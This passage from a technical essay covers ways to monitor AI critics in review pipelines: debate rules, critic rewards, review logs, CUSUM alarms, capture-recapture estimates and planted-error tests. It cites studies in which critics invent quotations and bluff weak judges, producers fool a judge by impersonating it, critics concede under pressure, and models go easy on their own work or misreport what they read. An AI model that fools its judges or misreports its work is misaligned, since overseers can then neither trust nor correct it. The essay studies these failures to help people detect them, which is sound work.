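*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a debate in which a prover divides its claim into smaller ones and an estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The estimator can express doubt without finding the exact error. For example, if an argument needs ten independent steps to all hold and the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 35% chance.

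The same example shows why the method needs stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts do not greatly change the probability of the whole. Raising the probability of each step from 90% to 99% would raise the probability of the conclusion from 35% to about 90%. The method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without it, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but a true argument may not be accepted.

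These guarantees also assume that the agents play well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in both roles on reading-comprehension questions and found that they settled into uninformative strategies or exploited weaknesses in the estimator. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what agents can learn through training. But they used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so their results are weak evidence about whether a stronger model could learn the game.

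### Newer tests with human and model judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue assigned sides on little-known scientific and technological topics. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. A rule required them to keep their arguments consistent with their assigned positions, because two models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing for the same view in different words.

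Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. Consultancy did not improve accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the judges ended up only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

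Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. A contrarian debate that helps a human reader of the tutoring synthesis might therefore not help an automated judge.

A judge's confidence can also mislead. Carro and colleagues found that people who were very confident after a debate were more often right. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that when debates were manipulated to exploit biases in human judgment, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Experience with debating didn't reliably protect judges. Confidence may be a useful guide only when neither debater has learned to exploit the judge.

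### Letting the critic agree, but only at the start

Elasky and colleagues tested a rule that falls between open debate and assigned sides. The critic reads a proposed answer, decides whether it agrees, and must keep that position throughout the debate. This lets it approve sound work but prevents it from withdrawing an objection under pressure. The judge sees both the answer and the task.

This helped in three of the five pairs of models tested on programming and logic problems, including Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro debating with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. It raised macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers) by about 14 to 16 points over consultancy under the main prompts. In those three pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as under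 consultancy. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairs.

In each successful pair, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairs, the critic had little or no advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without investigating it. These differences are a plausible explanation for why some pairs succeeded, but it is not well established because there were only five pairs.

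Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The simplest way to keep the critic from conceding may therefore be to record its objections and send them straight to a judge. In the case of the dropped bug, the judge would have seen C's report before R could talk C out of it. This would also use less compute than a debate.

### Paying the critic to win

Assigning sides prevents silence because the rules require each agent to argue its side. A reward can prevent it even when the instructions allow the critic to agree. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both producer and critic on difficult mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times. If a share $r$ of its verdicts favoured the solution, the producer's reward was $r$ and the critic's was $1-r$.

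Early in training, the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, even under a prompt that told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out steps the producer had skipped, but also to complain about trivial ambiguities in the question. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against every solution, led to the same behaviour.

Under this reward scheme, the critic scores higher when the judge is more likely to reject the work. If an objection raises that chance at all, the critic scores higher by objecting than by agreeing, even when it is certain that the work is sound. A critic that follows this incentive objects to everything, so the reader learns nothing from the fact that it objected. Any useful information has to come from the content of the objection or from the judge's check of it.

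A weak judge makes this worse. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic learned to invent quotations, falsely claim that the producer had misread the question, and emphasise its claims in bold and capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Even with the normal judge, the critic won almost every debate in early runs without a word limit by writing long objections. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

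Rebuttals helped here, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. With the weakened judge, letting the producer answer the critic kept the judge's verdicts more accurate and improved the producer's solutions. The judge probably gained more from hearing a reply because these critics had learned to bluff. A pipeline with an untrained critic may not need the extra round.

The adversarial critic still improved training overall. With it, the producer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Without it, accuracy peaked early at 72.6% and then fell, and the producer learned to fool the judge, for example by adding text that impersonated the judge. A critic can thus be useful as an opponent during training even if its individual objections are unreliable. This result comes from mathematics, where a judge can often check a claim by working through it, so false objections may be harder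 to expose in a synthesis.

A different payoff could make silence meaningful again. Suppose a critic earns 1 for a correct objection, loses $c$ for a false one and gets nothing for staying silent. If it thinks an objection has probability $q$ of being right, raising it pays on average when

$$q - c(1-q) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the critic should object when it is more than 50% sure, and with $c = 3$, when it is more than 75% sure. This is difficult to apply because someone has to establish which objections are false, as the meta-verifier tries to do for mathematical proofs.

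Kenton and colleagues tried something close to this in a separate experiment, using the known answers. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for correctly judging whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The model could therefore learn to recognise many sound solutions, but rewarding it for winning gave it no incentive to label them correct.

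## What the review record can reveal

Better rules and rewards can make a critic more likely to object, but someone running a pipeline still needs to know whether its critic is currently working. The easiest evidence to get is the record of past reviews. It can show that a critic has almost stopped objecting, but it is weaker evidence about whether the remaining objections are right.

### What to record

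A log that stores only "approved" or "not approved" can't separate the causes of silence. A more useful log would contain:

| What to record | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| The critic's first verdict, saved before any exchange with other agents | Whether a silent critic never objected or gave in |
| Each objection, with the passage it concerns and the evidence for it | Trivial, unsupported or copied objections |
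| Each concession, with the reason | Objections dropped without new evidence |
| The scope of the check | Approval of work that the critic barely examined |
| The change that followed | Objections that the producer ignored |
| The model version, the prompt and any failed review | Changes to the critic, and failures counted as approvals |

For the tutoring synthesis, the scope would include which of the forty papers the critic opened. The software's file access log is the best source for this, because a model may misreport what it read.

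Review logs need a separate label for failed reviews, because without one, failures can make a critic appear to have stopped disagreeing. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), one critic's provider limited how much text it could process per minute, which cut off 29% of its reviews. The pipeline counted the empty replies as approvals. After Tanveer shortened the critic's input and reran the reviews, the pipeline still could not read 16% of them.

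The log can also be incomplete. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, points out that security measures such as hash chains can show that nobody altered a log, but not that it contains every event. A simple safeguard is to number each review when the pipeline requests it, so that a missing review leaves a gap in the numbers.

### An alarm on the objection rate

The simplest alarm watches for long runs of approvals. A critic with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 should object to a fifth of the work it reviews even if all of it is flawless. The chance that it approves twenty flawless pieces in a row is

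$$(1-0.2)^{20} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2%. If some of the work is flawed and the critic is better than random, twenty approvals in a row are even less likely. Better work therefore can't easily explain a long run of approvals, because an active critic would still raise false alarms.

Counting consecutive approvals works only for critics that raise false alarms fairly often. Tanveer measured false-alarm rates of 35% and 2% for two critics of mathematical solutions. The critic with the 2% rate would approve 20 sound solutions in a row about two times in three. About 220 consecutive approvals from that critic would be as surprising as 20 from a critic with a 20% rate.

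The calculation also assumes that the reviews are independent and that the false-alarm rate is stable. The first assumption fails when the pieces of work are similar. Suppose the critic objects to 40% of sound syntheses about medicine and to none about education, and the two subjects are equally common. Its average false-alarm rate is 0.2, but it will approve any twenty sound education syntheses in a row. A new model version, a revised prompt or a shift towards simpler work can change the rate. The change may be an improvement if the critic has learned to raise fewer false alarms without missing more flaws.

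The 1.2% applies to one set of twenty reviews chosen in advance. If someone checks after every review, a run of twenty approvals will eventually occur by chance, on average once every 430 reviews of flawless work. The same problem affects a common way to monitor an AI judge, which compares its recent scores with a baseline after each new observation, using a test with a 5% error rate. In simulations where nothing changed, reported in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), this method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

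The alarm can also be slow. Suppose 30% of syntheses are flawed and the active critic from the earlier example loses half its strength, so that its hit rate falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and its false-alarm rate from 0.2 to 0.1. Its objection rate then falls from 35% to 17.5%, just below the 20% expected on flawless work. On average, it would take about 260 reviews to produce twenty approvals in a row. An alarm set against the usual 35% would react sooner, but it would also go off if the producer improved.

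An objection rate also doesn't measure how many errors the critic finds in each review. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the security flaws in C files with one flaw, but only 46% in files with nine. The log should therefore also record the number of objections relative to the length of the work.

Turning the expected objection rate into a target would make it an unreliable measure. Briand, El Emam and colleagues warn in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* that setting thresholds for the number of defects can tempt human inspectors to find just enough to pass. A model told to object to a fifth of the work it reviews could also meet its target without examining anything.

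### A cumulative test for gradual decline

A critic in gradual decline may still object often enough to break up long runs of approvals. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up weaker evidence over many reviews. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends the method for small shifts and gradual drift, and hospitals use it to monitor surgical deaths. The score after review $t$ is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + W_t)$$

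where $W_t$ is the logarithm of how much more likely the latest verdict would be from a declining critic than from a healthy one. If the healthy objection rate is $\theta_0$ and the rate that should cause concern is $\theta_1$, the weights are

$$W_t = \ln\frac{1-\theta_1}{1-\theta_0} \text{ for an approval}, \qquad W_t = \ln\frac{\theta_1}{\theta_0} \text{ for an objection.}$$

With $\theta_0 = 0.2$ and $\theta_1 = 0.1$, each approval adds 0.118 and each objection subtracts 0.693. Dividing both by 0.118 and rounding gives a rule someone could apply by hand: each approval adds 1, each objection subtracts 6, and the total never goes below zero. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that the floor at zero stops a long run of good results from hiding a later decline.

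The alarm goes off when the score reaches a chosen limit. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real decline. The table compares a limit of 25 with the rule of twenty straight approvals, assuming independent reviews:

| Share of reviews with an objection | Average reviews until 20 straight approvals | Average reviews until the score reaches 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no decline) | 429 | 474 |
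| 15% | 165 | 141 |
| 10% | 72 | 61 |
| 5% | 36 | 36 |
| 0% | 20 | 25 |

The cumulative test is modestly better at detecting a partial decline, even though it raises fewer false alarms. The simpler rule is faster if the critic stops objecting altogether. A pipeline can run both, since they need only a list of verdicts, but together they will raise more false alarms than either would alone.

An alarm doesn't identify what changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on randomly chosen cases, and notes that rising disagreement could come from a change in the judge, the system it judges, or the mix of cases.

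Li separates changes in the judge from changes in the work by having the current judge regularly re-rate a fixed set of items that people have already rated. Neither the items nor the human ratings change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ratings must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, average ratings rose on eight of nine scales, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 fixed items and one re-rating for every five new pieces of work, the method detected the switch in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, typically after about 500 pieces of work. With 50 items and one re-rating for every twenty pieces, it did so in only 7% of runs.

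### Estimating the errors that nobody found

When two critics review the same work separately, the overlap between their objections can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. This method is called capture–recapture, after the way biologists mark the animals they catch on one day and count how many of those they catch on another day are already marked. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992.

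Suppose one critic finds 12 errors in the tutoring synthesis, another finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second critic has found 8 of the first critic's 12 errors, or two-thirds. If it finds two-thirds of all errors, its 10 errors imply a total of 15. In general, if the critics find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors with $m$ in common, the estimate is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

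The critics have found 14 different errors between them, so the estimate suggests that one remains.

A table of the same errors shows where this can go wrong:

| | Second critic found it | Second critic missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First critic found it | 8 | 4 |
| First critic missed it | 2 | $x$ |

If the critics find errors independently, then $8x = 4 \times 2$, so $x = 1$. If they tend to find and miss the same errors, then $8x$ is greater than 8, so more than one error remains. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves that the formula gives only a minimum when the critics' results are positively related in this way.

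The overlap between the critics' findings can't reveal errors that neither critic could detect. Suppose there are five more errors that can be detected only from papers neither critic received. The critics still find 12 and 10 errors, with 8 in common, so the estimate remains 15, although the true total is 20.

Song planted 150 errors, so the experiment can be used to check the formula with real critics. In the mixed pair, the Claude review found 56 errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors in total. By that estimate, about 17 errors remained unfound, but the true number was 65. For two Claude reviews in the same experiment, the estimate would have been below 80.

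Estimates based on human inspections show the same bias. Briand and colleagues tested six versions of the method on inspections by NASA professionals of requirements documents with known defects. The estimates were usually too low, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions had a median error of 5% to 16%. These versions allowed some defects to be harder to find than others, which matters because inspectors tend to find the same easy ones. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that the method underestimated the remaining faults.

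False objections can instead push the estimate up. If three of the first critic's 12 objections are false and the second critic did not repeat them, the correct estimate is 9 × 10 / 8, or about 11 errors. Someone therefore has to check the objections before counting them. Objections can also vary widely when the same model reviews the same code repeatedly. The security company Snyk (2026) ran each Claude review five times. Of the 161 findings that did not match its reference list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. Such low overlap could mean that many real errors remain, or that many of the findings are false.

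Critics with different specialisms also overlap less. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers mostly commented on different paragraphs of research papers. Treating a person and a model as interchangeable critics could therefore make the estimate far too high.

The estimate also depends on matching the critics' objections correctly. If the pipeline recognises only six of the eight shared errors because the critics worded the others differently, the estimate rises from 15 to 20. If it instead mistakes two unrelated pairs of objections for shared errors, $m$ rises from 8 to 10 and the estimate falls to 12. Theodoro found a similar problem when using three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. In one environment, the method's 95% intervals contained the true number 95% of the time with exact matching, but only 40% of the time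 when the software matched actions by their effects, and nothing in the output indicated that the estimate had become unreliable.

Capture–recapture is therefore most useful as a warning. If the overlap suggests that many errors remain and someone has checked the objections, another review is probably worthwhile. An estimate that almost no errors remain is weak evidence that the work is sound.

The overlap can also help you decide whether to add another critic. Chang and Zhang show that if the critics are interchangeable, one more will find, on average, at most as many new errors as the number found by exactly one existing critic, divided by the number of existing critics. In the tutoring example, that limit is (4 + 2) / 2, or three. It doesn't apply to a new kind of critic or to a person with better access to the sources.

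Checking a random sample of what the critics passed is the only way to measure what they missed without making assumptions about the critics. In Chang and Zhang's example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts find 120 of those acceptable. The overlaps between the reviewers' selections suggest that they missed at least 150 more acceptable papers. Checking 192 of the 800 papers they didn't select would estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. The required sample doesn't grow with the number of critics, so this approach could be practical for claims in a large collection of syntheses.

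### Disagreement in name only

A critic can keep objecting at the same rate while its objections lose their value. Three signs in the log may reveal this, though there seems to be little evidence on how reliably they identify an inactive critic.

One is a growing share of trivial objections. Suppose the contrarian critic objects to 20 of 40 syntheses in both January and June. In January, 12 of the 20 objections would have changed a conclusion if correct, but in June only three would have. Neither alarm would go off. To catch this, the pipeline could track only the objections that would change a conclusion if correct. A separate judge should decide what each objection would change, because a critic can make a spelling complaint sound serious.

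Withdrawing objections without new evidence is another sign that a critic has stopped disagreeing. A critic that objects to papers missing from a literature review has good reason to withdraw the objection if it learns that the client excluded them. If it withdraws after the producer merely repeats that the review was comprehensive, it has probably given in. Readers of the log can tell these cases apart if the critic must cite the passage, calculation or instruction that answered each objection it withdraws. A high withdrawal rate alone is ambiguous, since a critic that raises many false alarms ought to withdraw many of them.

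The third sign is that a second critic repeats the first critic's wording. Two critics may name the same paper or number because they each found the same error, so similar wording matters most if the second critic could see the first one's report. Unless the second critic adds something, such as another passage or an independent calculation, the pipeline should count the repeated objection as the same objection and not as confirmation.

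*Deep QA Skill*, a set of instructions for running AI reviews, includes several similar checks. Critics get a list of known defects and must not report them again. Each critic must also write the best reply the author could make to each of its objections. If the critic can't write a plausible reply, the objection becomes a minor note, which is an odd rule because some serious errors have no plausible defence. Judges first rate each objection without seeing how serious the critic thought it was, then rate it again with more information. The system records a warning if the second round confirms all or none of the first round's ratings.

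Total agreement is a good reason to look closer, but it proves little in a small batch. A judge that independently confirms 80% of ratings would confirm a whole batch of five about a third of the time. Disagreement doesn't prove that the judge is paying attention either, because random ratings would also produce it. Chang and Zhang make the more general point that if agents rely on the same flawed view of the work, no amount of data on their verdicts alone can separate a correct consensus from a wrong one.

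### Whether objections change the work

A critic can raise correct objections and still have no effect because the producer ignores them. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured the uptake of criticism on 4,181 competition problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark. They compared two ways of organising agents that all ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

In the reviewer pipeline, one agent plans a solution, another produces an answer, and a reviewer decides whether to submit it or send it back. The producer can acknowledge an objection without changing its answer. In the shared discussion, three agents work on one visible answer. Any of them can revise it, and all three must approve it before submission.

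| Measure | Reviewer pipeline | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that pointed to a real error (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful objections that changed the next answer (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful objections that led to a correct next answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept after a false objection | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often than the discussion's, but its useful objections changed the answer much less often. Dividing the repair rate by the uptake rate suggests that changed answers were also less likely to be correct in the pipeline, at about 15% compared with 31% in the discussion.

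The discussion and the pipeline differ in several ways, including who can see and edit the answer, who must approve it, and how the agents communicate. The discussion also used about 616,000 tokens per problem, compared with 400,000 for the pipeline. Part of the discussion's high uptake comes from its rules, which let an objecting agent replace the shared answer itself. The experiment is good evidence that precision and uptake can differ sharply, but it can't establish that low uptake caused the pipeline's lower accuracy.

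Yang and colleagues also tried changing only how objections reached the pipeline's producer. When the producer had to acknowledge each objection, uptake fell from 33.6% to 17.5% and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The producer could apparently satisfy the rule with a polite reply. Placing the objections in the text the producer was working from raised accuracy to 86.3%, even though uptake, at 22.7%, was still lower than in the original pipeline.

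A smaller test with Gemma 3 27B supports the same conclusion. Uptake was 9.2% in the pipeline and 74.2% in the discussion, yet the pipeline solved more problems (65.6% versus 58.7%). A producer that changes its answer after every objection will also accept the false ones, and weaker agents may make worse revisions. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it gave reviewers an explicit menu of actions. The menu stopped one of two models from overturning correct decisions, but that model also declined to make useful corrections.

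A log should therefore record what happened after each objection as well as whether the answer changed. Tanveer did this for 100 olympiad problems, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the producer and three different critics:

| Critic | Objections | Wrong answer repaired | Right answer damaged | Answer unchanged | Wrong answer replaced by another wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 59 | 9 | 3 | 24 | 23 |
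| gpt-oss-20b | 28 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The most active critic was not the most useful. Review by gpt-oss-20b raised accuracy from 52% to 64%. Self-review raised it to 58%, but that gain could be due to chance. Review by Llama changed none of the 100 answers and doubled token use.

Self-review objected to 18 right answers. The producer ignored 15 of those objections and acted on the other three, making all three answers wrong. Self-review looks fairly safe in this table because it damaged so few right answers, but a producer that acted on more of the objections might have done much worse with the same critic.

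The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers. The log of a tutoring synthesis would record only that the producer ignored an objection, and someone would have to read the papers to find out whether the objection was good. Checking separate random samples of ignored and accepted objections would give a rough estimate of how often the producer dismisses good objections and how often it acts on bad ones.

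## Testing a critic with known errors

A review log can't show what the critic missed, because nobody knows how many errors the work contained. Planting known errors in the work and sending it through the usual review directly measures the share the critic catches. This takes more effort than counting objections, but it can also show where in the pipeline an objection disappears.

### Setting up the test

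The first step is to choose the errors. Zubeldia and colleagues used four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and general problems) at three levels of severity. For citations, a subtle error is a slightly misquoted value, a clear error is the wrong method attributed to the cited paper, and a blatant error is a reversal of the paper's conclusion. In the tutoring synthesis, a subtle error might be an effect size changed from 0.21 to 0.27, a clear error a reading study counted as a maths study, and a blatant error a large benefit reported from a study that found none.

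The set of planted errors should include deletions and some errors that are hard to find. Litvak discarded a first set because the models found the errors too easily, then made the test harder by removing text as well as altering it. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated.

The next step is to edit the work without leaving other clues. *Time to REFLECT*, a 2026 benchmark for judges of AI research agents, required each edit to be plausible, confined to one place and as small as possible. Otherwise a judge might notice a change in length or style and miss the error. Two people also checked each pair of versions to confirm that the altered one contained the intended failure, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major problem.

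These checks matter because some planted errors do no harm. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) planted defects in diagrams that show a software system's main concepts and how they relate. When they inspected 79 difficult cases, they found ten in which the change had barely made the diagram worse, so a critic that ignored it would not have missed a real error.

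The critic should receive the altered work by the usual route, with the usual prompt and no hint that it is a test. If the critic can open files, it must not have access to the answer key or the original version. Planting one error in each piece is simplest, since a critic that finds one blatant error might stop looking for others.

A catch should count only if the objection identifies the planted error. The hit rate used so far is looser because it counts any objection to a flawed piece. Even under the stricter rule, a critic can score well by objecting to almost everything. In Delcourt and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex caught nearly the same share of planted defects (86.6% and 87.1%). But when people checked the two models' objections to unaltered diagrams, they judged 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's valid, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3-Codex's.

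The test therefore needs controls, which go through the same review without a planted error. A control may still contain real errors, so someone has to check the objections to it. This is difficult even for specialists. The annotators in Delcourt and colleagues' study initially agreed on only 65% of the objections. Controls should also resemble the altered pieces, because controls without equations would make a critic look more reliable than it is. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran automated checks on the leading systems' objections to clean papers, the checks judged 30% of the mathematical objections false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, but only 3% of the general ones.

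The planted errors must not reach a client. The safest method is to edit only copies and let the originals continue through the pipeline. If the producer revises a copy in response to the critic, the revised copy should be discarded too, because the planted error may have affected other passages. As a backup, the pipeline can keep a list of planted sentences and block any document that contains one.

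### How many errors to plant

Suppose the owner of the pipeline plants one error in each of five syntheses and sounds an alarm if the critic catches none or only one. If the critic's hit rate is $h$ and the five results are independent, the chance of an alarm is

$$P(\text{alarm}) = (1-h)^5 + 5h(1-h)^4$$

For a critic with a hit rate of 0.7, this is 0.002 + 0.028, or about 3%. For one with a hit rate of 0.2, it is 0.328 + 0.410, or about 74%. Five errors are thus enough to catch a severe decline most of the time, but they often miss a moderate one:

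| Planted errors | Alarm if the critic catches | Hit rate 0.7 | Hit rate 0.5 | Hit rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 or fewer | 3% | 19% | 74% |
| 10 | 4 or fewer | 5% | 38% | 97% |
| 20 | 10 or fewer | 5% | 59% | over 99% |
| 50 | 29 or fewer | 5% | 90% | over 99% |

Repeating a small test also works. A weekly test with five new errors would wrongly flag the healthy critic about once every 32 weeks. It would have a 93% chance of flagging the critic with a 0.2 hit rate within two weeks.

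If the critic catches nothing at all, the result puts an upper limit on its hit rate. A critic with hit rate $h$ misses all of $n$ errors with probability $(1-h)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% limit:

$$h_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a critic catches none of twenty known errors, its hit rate is therefore probably below about 14%. By the same formula, a critic that raises no false alarms on twenty sound pieces probably has a false-alarm rate below about 14%.

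Conclusions about a single type of error are much weaker. If five of the twenty errors are omissions and the critic misses all five, its true hit rate for omissions could still be as high as 45%. A separate test with more errors of that type would give stronger evidence about a suspected blind spot.

### Precedents in software and baggage screening

Software engineers have long used mutation testing, which plants errors in a program to check its tests. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as deleting a statement, and runs the tests. If a test fails, it has "killed" the altered version, or mutant. A mutant that survives points to behaviour that no test checks.

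At Google, artificial errors have been a fairly good guide to real ones. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had fixed. For 70% of them, mutation testing of the change that introduced the bug would have reported a mutant (an artificial error) that the existing tests missed but the tests added with the fix caught. Writing a test for that mutant at the time might have prevented the bug.

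The researchers also inspected 50 of the bugs that no mutant matched, and found 23 that no obvious type of mutation would have imitated. Mutation testing can help assess whether code implements an algorithm correctly, but not whether it is the right algorithm. Planted errors in a synthesis have a similar limit. They can test whether the critic notices a wrong effect size, but are much less useful for testing whether it notices that the producer chose the wrong forty papers.

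Petrović and colleagues found that on more than 90% of the lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none. Similar planted errors are probably redundant in the same way, so twenty altered effect sizes may provide little more information than a few. The percentages in the alarm table assume independent results, so they are too optimistic for such a set. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) recommends excluding duplicate mutants and "equivalent" ones, which do not change how the program behaves.

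The evidence is less favourable for code written by AI. For *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi (2026) collected more than 6,000 faulty programs written by language models. Mutation testing exposed the faults only marginally better than simpler measures of how much code the tests run. Planted errors based on typical human mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to whether a critic can find a model's mistakes.

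*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes threat image projection, which adds stored images of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real bags. Airports use it to measure how well screeners perform and to give them feedback. They also use it to show screeners threats more often, because people tend to miss targets they rarely see.

This tendency can be large. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that false alarms fall when targets are rare. People become less willing to say they have seen something, like a critic drifting towards approval. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe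 trials* reports that the effect also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners, and that training does not remove it.

Planting more targets doesn't reliably make people better searchers. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. These bursts also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each image.

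Planted errors can measure an AI critic's performance as they do a human screener's, but their other benefits probably don't carry over. A critic that reviews each synthesis in a fresh session has no record of earlier reviews, so a run of sound work can't make it complacent. Feedback can improve it only if someone adds that feedback to its prompt or training. A critic that reviews many pieces in one long conversation, or keeps a memory of past verdicts, might behave more like a human screener. This seems to be untested, but a team could check by placing the same planted error early and late in a long run of sound work.

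The rare-target effect is more relevant to the people who read the critic's reports. If almost every objection turns out to be false, they may start to dismiss the rare correct one. Planted errors can test this too, as long as the readers don't know which objections are about planted errors.

### Testing the critic on its own work

Most planted-error tests use work written by a person or another model. These tests can overstate the share of errors a critic will catch if it normally reviews its own work in the conversation that produced it. This is because self-attribution bias, a model's leniency toward work it sees as its own, is strongest when the model actually produced the work. A team that sets a pass mark using another model's patches might therefore approve far more bad patches than it expects.

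An on-policy test needs flawed work that the critic's own model has just produced. To get ordinary bugs, Khullar and colleagues chose software issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, which made wrong patches more likely, and used the projects' tests to identify the wrong patches. To get security flaws, they planted misleading comments in the code to lead the model into the error, and kept only the cases in which it had followed the comments.

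The second method would also work for the tutoring synthesis. The tester could remove six papers with null results from the folder that the producer reads, but give the critic all forty. The producer would then write, in its own words, a synthesis with a known omission. If the critic approves it both in the production conversation and in a fresh session, the conversation is not the main problem.

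This comparison, the attribution test, is the first of two useful paired tests. The critic judges the same text once as its own work and once as someone else's. The text should appear in the critic's own earlier reply in one version and in a user's message in the other, because labels like "you wrote this" had little effect on code ratings. Tsui notes that many commercial models don't let users write text into the model's reply. A tester can still have the model produce the work and then paste it into a fresh session.

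Pairing makes a small test more informative, because only the pieces that receive different verdicts matter. Suppose the critic reviews 40 flawed pieces in both settings and objects to ten only in the fresh session and two only in the production conversation. If the setting made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The test should also include sound pieces. If objections to them fall just as much in the production conversation, the critic has become more lenient overall but may not have become worse at telling good work from bad.

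The on-policy test also has a weakness, because a model that misses an error it made naturally may not know the right answer. Planting identical errors in both positions, as Tsui did, avoids this problem. A thorough test would use planted errors to find out whether the critic can use what it knows, and natural errors to find out how much this matters in practice.

### Reversing the conclusion

The second paired test keeps the evidence the same and reverses the conclusion. One version of the tutoring synthesis concludes that tutoring raises maths scores, and the other concludes that it doesn't. The studies, effect sizes and tables are identical. A fresh session reviews each version, with these possible results:

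| Original conclusion | Reversed conclusion | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Objects | The critic's verdict depends on the evidence |
| Approves | Approves | The critic isn't comparing the conclusion with the evidence |
| Objects | Objects | The critic objects to everything, or the evidence supports neither conclusion |
| Objects | Approves | The original conclusion is wrong, or the critic favours the other one |

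Approving both versions is the clearest sign of an inactive critic, and checking for it doesn't require knowing the true effect of tutoring. The test works best when the original conclusion is firm, because if the evidence is weak, a critic could reasonably approve both "tutoring probably helps a little" and "tutoring has no clear benefit".

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because reversing one sentence can create an obvious contradiction with the rest of the text, which a critic could detect without checking any source. The tester should therefore change the abstract, headings and discussion to match the reversed sentence. Using syntheses on several topics, including some where the evidence contradicts popular belief, also helps. Otherwise the critic may pass by relying on prior assumptions about tutoring.

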